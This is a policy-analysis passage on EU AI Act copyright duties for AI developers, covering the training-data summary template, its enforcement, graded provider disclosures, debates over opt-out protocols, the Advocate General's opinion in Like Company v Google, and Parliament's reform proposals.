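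Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation and that Europe is "heading down the wrong path ...". Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright provisions "an over-reach" in a statement quoted in Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*. The Act still requires both companies to have a copyright policy.

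On the day the code was published, CCIA Europe still complained of a "disproportionate burden" in *EU's Final GPAI Code Imposes Disproportionate Burden* (2025). The Brussels think tank Bruegel, in *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), explained the signatures by the code's vague wording, which gives the AI Office much room for interpretation and will have reassured developers. That explanation fits the clauses on "proportionate" safeguards and "generally agreed" protocols, but not the one on robots.txt, which refers to an exact technical specification.

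### How much the template could demand

The template gave creators a better chance than the code of finding out what developers had used. In December 2024, Bensamoun and colleagues explained to CSPLA, the French culture ministry's advisory council on copyright, why they thought the Act permits a list of protected works. Some stakeholders argued that Recital 108 rules this out because it spares the AI Office a work-by-work assessment. Bensamoun and colleagues replied that the recital limits what the AI Office must check, not what a provider must publish. They wanted providers to list the address of every harvested page, with the date, and thought that companies able to build models with billions of parameters could manage a list of billions of addresses. They accepted that providers could keep the names of their licensing partners secret.

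Their answer on Recital 108 is convincing. The claim that a complete list of pages would still be a "summary" is harder to accept, especially as Recital 107 gives "the main data collections" as an example of what to list. The European Commission decided in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025, that requiring details of specific works would go beyond the Act.

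The AI Office consulted on an outline of the template that covered only the top 10% of domains and the "main" or "large" datasets. Rightsholders and civil society groups asked for a complete list of websites. Providers opposed naming any domains and wanted to decide for themselves which datasets were large. The Commission kept the 10% and wrote its own definition of "large".

### What providers must disclose

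The template begins with general information about the provider, the model and the training data: the types of content, the languages, the date of the newest material and the approximate size. Providers give the size of text data as one of three ranges, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so its upper limit is ten thousand times its lower limit.

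The main part concerns sources, and the amount of detail varies greatly:

- **Public datasets.** The provider must name and link to each large one, meaning a dataset that makes up more than 3% of all the public-dataset material of its type, such as text or images. A general description is enough for the rest.
- **Licensed data.** The provider states whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders and for which types of content. It need not name the licensors.
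- **Other private datasets.** The provider lists the main ones if their use is publicly known and otherwise describes them in general terms.
- **Crawled data.** The provider names its crawlers, explains their purpose and behaviour, gives the months in which collection began and ended, describes the kinds of sites and lists the top domains.
- **User data, synthetic data and other sources.** The provider names any models on the market that generated training data for it, and describes in general terms the services that supplied user data. Books that it scanned itself fall under other sources, for which it writes a short account.

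Under the 3% threshold, a provider that took 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets would have to name only the datasets that contributed more than 300 billion. A collection of 200,000 novels of 100,000 words each comes to 20 billion words, or somewhat under 30 billion tokens, so the provider could leave it unnamed and mention it in a general description of its smaller datasets.

The last part of the template covers the provider's measures for respecting opt-outs and removing illegal content. The mandatory parts don't cover material that a model retrieves while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on it.

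### Two million domains

The Commission ranks domains by the amount of content the provider has scraped from them, "in a representative manner" across text, images and other types. The ranking does not depend on a site's popularity or the value of its contents. Large providers must list the top 10% of domains. Small and medium-sized firms must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so any of these firms that has scraped more than 20,000 domains has to list only 1,000.

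Suppose a large provider and a small one have each scraped 2 million domains. The large provider lists 10% of them, or 200,000. The small one lists only 1,000, because 5% would be 100,000, which exceeds its cap of 1,000. A few big sites hold much of the material on the web, so even these lists may account for a large share of what each company scraped. But they leave out 1.8 million of the large provider's domains and 1,999,000 of the small one's.

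The novelist's own website, with a few chapters and a list of readings, will almost certainly not be listed, and she can't tell from its absence whether the provider skipped her site or scraped all of it. Her publisher's site might make the longer list, but she would learn only that the provider used something from it, since the template requires the domain and not the page. The same is true if she writes on a large blogging platform. But a newspaper group that finds its domain near the top has a good reason to open licensing talks.

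Domains from collections such as Common Crawl do not appear on the list, because the template treats these collections as public datasets. This can help the novelist, because once a provider has named a Common Crawl release, she can look for her site in that release's public index. However, the provider may have filtered her pages out before training.

For domains missing from the list, the Commission recommends that rightsholders be able to ask a provider whether it scraped a particular domain and used the content for training, and that the provider answer in good faith. This suits the novelist, who knows the address of her own site. Bensamoun and colleagues had seen evidence of providers demanding that rightsholders identify both the work and the place where the provider had supposedly found it, which outsiders can rarely do. This process is voluntary, but if a provider ignores her, she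 can still seek information through the courts under the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, though she would first need an infringement case.

### Reactions to the package

In a joint statement on 30 July 2025, a broad coalition of creators' and rightsholders' organisations rejected the code, the template and the Commission's accompanying guidelines. They said the package did not address their core concerns, despite their detailed contributions to the drafting, and called on the Commission to revisit it. Their disappointment is easiest to understand with the template, which was mandatory, unlike the code. It did not require a full list of domains, which would have let a novelist check whether a provider had scraped her site.

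Bruegel, by contrast, considers full transparency an illusion because, like Buick, it sees no affordable way to negotiate licences with millions of small rightsholders. It thinks the short domain list avoids this problem by leaving out small publishers, but may bias training data against Europe's smaller languages and cultures. Bruegel attributes the list to the code, although it belongs to the template, and does not explain how the bias would arise. A site missing from the list can still be in the training data. The bias is more likely to come from opt-outs, if small publishers reserve their rights and no developer thinks their archives are worth the cost of a licence. The list affects authors more directly. Because it ranks sites by volume, an Estonian novelist is probably less likely than an English one to find her publisher on it.

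## Disclosure, enforcement and the copyright review since August 2025

Both copyright duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them or fine providers until 2 August 2026. The Act caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to publish a training-data summary.

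### What providers published

By 12 January 2026, an exhaustive search had found only five public summaries, none from the major providers. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assesses these five and sets out a method for grading later ones. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla.

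Their method gives each summary two grades. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade reflects whether people can find the document and understand it well enough to act on it, for example to enforce their copyright. The grades are based on 242 checks, 46 of which concern crawled data. Outsiders can't compare a summary with the training data, so a provider that left out an embarrassing source could still get a good grade.

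Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August, reported average grades of mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* later listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with a summary in August, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had also published summaries by the later count.

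The rise from 20 to 46 missing summaries does not show that compliance got worse, because developers kept releasing models and the Lab had announced in August that it would count closely related models separately. For example, OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lab accepts that Sol may not need its own summary if OpenAI built it on Luna, so some of the 46 may not be breaches.

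The grades vary widely between providers:

| Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | B+ to A | A+ |
| Google | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | C to C+ | D+ |
| Midjourney | D | D+ |

Pleias is a small French company that trains on openly licensed and public-domain material, and Apertus is an open model from Swiss public institutions. Bitkom had warned in 2023 that detailed disclosure would deter start-ups, yet a small company earned the best grades. This is good evidence that the form is not too burdensome. It is weaker evidence about whether disclosure threatens trade secrets, because developers that use open data have few to protect.

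The most serious gap concerns crawled websites. The template requires a list of top domains, but in August the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the sites it crawled. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and Anthropic's summary contained no information on scraped domains. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, but not which release. So the novelist can't look for her publisher in a list of domains, and she doesn't know which Common Crawl index to search for her own site.

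Other entries were vague or hard to find. Mistral did not identify its crawlers, so website owners could not tell which ones to block. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with its model documentation.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's approach before then as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

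More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies but said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they were among those contacted.

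Companies must by law answer the Commission's requests. If a company does not, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond. The Commission can also evaluate a model, tell a company to take specific measures and, as a last resort, fine it up to 3% of turnover. In its later count, the AI Accountability Lab still described the investigation of the summaries as under way.

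Virkkunen's criteria cover companies that stayed silent, but a provider could publish a poor summary, answer the informal questions and receive no request. The AI Office could go further without the work-by-work assessment that Recital 108 says it need not do, because it can see that the list of domains is missing just by reading the summary.

### Which opt-outs count

The code of practice obliges signatories to follow robots.txt, but they must follow other opt-out protocols only if these are formal standards or generally agreed. The Commission therefore consulted on which protocols could be generally agreed from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, as CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* records. It planned to settle a list in workshops, publish it and review it at least every two years.

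By September 2026 there was still no agreed list. *Copyright & AI* (2026), published on 2 September by the lobby group CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project, reports that participants from all sides disagreed at the first workshop in June and that the Commission postponed the second. CCIA also complained that the Commission had kept technology trade associations out of the workshops, leaving developers underrepresented. The complaint is reasonable because the process was meant to produce general agreement, although individual AI companies could apply to take part.

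CCIA considered all seven of the protocols under discussion unfit and objected most to two of them. One was the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), developed by French publishers, which lets a website declare that it reserves its text and data mining rights. The other was the Creator Assertions Working Group's protocol (CAWG), which attaches the reservation to an individual file as metadata. CCIA argued that such metadata can be altered, is routinely stripped from files and doesn't reliably show who owns a work.

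Stripping metadata mainly hurts the author, whose rights reservation disappears, and does the developer no harm. Authors still have good reason to want metadata, because it can stay with a photograph or chapter that someone copies to another site. CCIA makes a stronger argument when it warns that developers would have to support several competing protocols, which is harder for a small company than for Google. It would rather leave standard-setting to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the robots.txt standard.

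The Commission told Parliament in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* that it was also completing a study of a central opt-out registry. The registry would use digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a work's content. A developer could check a file against the registry and recognise a reserved work wherever it found the copy. This would suit the novelist better than any of the protocols, because she could reserve her rights without access to her publisher's website.

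In its 2026 position paper *Update on AI & Copyright*, Bitkom opposes a registry. It argues that people could register works they do not own, and that developers could not assume unregistered works were free to use. The first objection is a good reason to check applicants' identities. The second is correct but applies equally to robots.txt, since an author whose site has no such file may have reserved her rights another way.

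*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Meta-funded policy brief for the Lisbon Council, calls the EU's opt-out system balanced but says it depends on clear criteria for a valid reservation of rights, which in practice means standardised, machine-readable formats. Developers made some progress on their own in the autumn. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) mentions a common robots.txt signal against AI training that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect. The signal could fix one of the weaknesses Communia identified in 2024, when a website had no way to refuse AI training to every crawler at once.

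### Like Company v Google

The first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union comes from Hungary. Like Company, which runs several news websites, sued Google, claiming that Google used its articles to train the models behind the chatbot Gemini and to answer users' questions. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the company relies on a separate right in the 2019 directive that protects press publishers against certain online uses of their publications, rather than claiming copyright in the articles.

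Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who independently advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, delivered the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) on 3 November. A Hungarian court had asked two questions about training and two about the answers given by Google's chatbot, Gemini. Szpunar advised the judges to reject the training questions as hypothetical. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he reasoned that there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use", the only use the press publishers' right covers.

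Creators had been raising the lack of evidence as a problem since 2023. The claim by Like Company covers June 2023 to May 2024, before any provider had to publish a summary. A summary might not have helped much, since providers have disclosed few details since then. Even with perfect records, the company would still have faced Szpunar's other objection.

Szpunar answered the training questions anyway, in case the judges wanted his view. In his view, training involves copying protected works. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), which Google funded, argues instead that training as such is not reproduction because it encodes statistical patterns. But Szpunar also concludes that the mining exception generally permits the copying, so developers do not need that argument to train lawfully.

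He checked this conclusion against the three-step test, which limits copyright exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm rightsholders. In his view, the test does not require a narrower reading. If the Court agreed, the creators who denied that the exception covers generative AI would lose their main argument.

Szpunar also interprets the exception's two conditions, as Cornelißen explains. In his view, lawful access rules out using obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, and getting around technical barriers. He accepts robots.txt as a valid opt-out, and even a website's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. That would help the novelist if her site's terms include her reservation, although she would have to show that crawlers could interpret it. He refers rightsholders to the AI Act's public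 summary to check whether developers have respected their opt-outs, but the summaries so far don't make this possible because they do not name the sites.

Szpunar also considers whether EU law can protect works against training outside the European Union, which Recital 106 had left in dispute. He warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional. If the judges accept his advice on admissibility, they will not have to decide whether EU law can protect works from training abroad or how far the mining exception extends. The Commission and Bitkom had both expected the case to clarify the exception. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had urged the Court to be cautious because the facts in the reference were unclear.

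Szpunar thinks the judges should rule on the chatbot's answers. In his view, an answer based on a retrieved article can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot bypassed a paywall, or if the answer copies the article's wording so closely that readers no longer need the original. Facts remain free to use. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun deliberating but have not set a date for the judgment.

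### Parliament's demands and the replies

Parliament had already called for new rules in its resolution of 10 March 2026, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. Axel Voss, who had also steered the 2019 directive through Parliament, was the member responsible for the resolution. It has no legal force, and only the Commission can propose the legislation Parliament requested. The Commission was then preparing its review of the 2019 directive.

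| Issue | Parliament | Commission's reply | Bitkom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Itemised list of all protected content used | Monitor the template and explore additional ways to inform rightsholders | No requirements beyond the existing framework |
| Incomplete disclosure | Courts should presume that the provider used the work | Investigate ways to strengthen rightsholders' position in enforcement | No presumption |
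| Training abroad | EU copyright law should apply to any model on the EU market | No position | Contrary to the territorial principle of copyright |
| Payment | Negotiated licences and a possible solution for past uses | Explore measures that make licensing easier | Voluntary licences only |

The demand for an itemised list revives the drafting problem of 2023, because providers would have to separate protected works from the rest. A complete list of domains would be more practical and would still let the novelist check her website. Parliament also proposed that the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO) notify rightsholders when a developer uses their work. France had suggested a similar intermediary in 2024, but to replace public disclosure.

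Today an author who sues must show that the provider used her book. Under Parliament's proposed presumption, if the provider had not fully met its disclosure duties, the court would assume that it had used the book unless the provider proved otherwise. A provider that lost would also pay the author's reasonable legal costs.

Bitkom calls this unworkable because copyright is unregistered and models train on billions of data points. The objection is convincing if a provider can escape the presumption only by producing Parliament's itemised list, since even an honest provider might be unable to produce it. The objection would be much weaker if the presumption applied to providers that leave required entries in the template blank, because they could avoid the presumption by naming their top domains, as they already have to.

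In 2023, Bitkom asked negotiators to delete the disclosure rule. It now calls the summary proportionate and says that keeping the requirement "remains essential". It advises rightsholders to look for their domains in the summaries and to search the datasets that providers name. The advice is sensible, but it only works if providers fill in those entries. Bitkom also argues that lawmakers should not add new duties before the current ones have had time to work. The poor summaries partly support this argument, because many of their faults breach existing rules that the AI Office can now enforce.

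The Commission collected further views in the autumn through a targeted consultation on copyright, creativity and innovation. The main unresolved subject is payment to rightsholders. Parliament wants rightsholders to negotiate with developers, individually or through voluntary collective licences, and to remain free to refuse. It opposes a global licence that would let developers train on everything for a flat fee. Negotiation would give authors more control than a flat fee, but Buick's objection about the cost of so many small negotiations still applies.

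A levy would avoid those negotiations by charging AI companies a general fee, as some countries add a charge to storage devices to compensate for private copying. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), written for the consultation, proposes a levy to finance a fund for openly available information. The paper explicitly rules out a right to remuneration, so the novelist could not claim a share for the use of her book.

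Bitkom rejects levies, arguing that they are expensive to administer, bear little relation to how companies train their models, and could make developers pay again for content they have licensed. Lawmakers could deal with double payment by deducting licence fees from the levy. Paying individual authors according to use would be much harder, because a fund would need to know which works the developers had used, and the public summaries do not contain that information.
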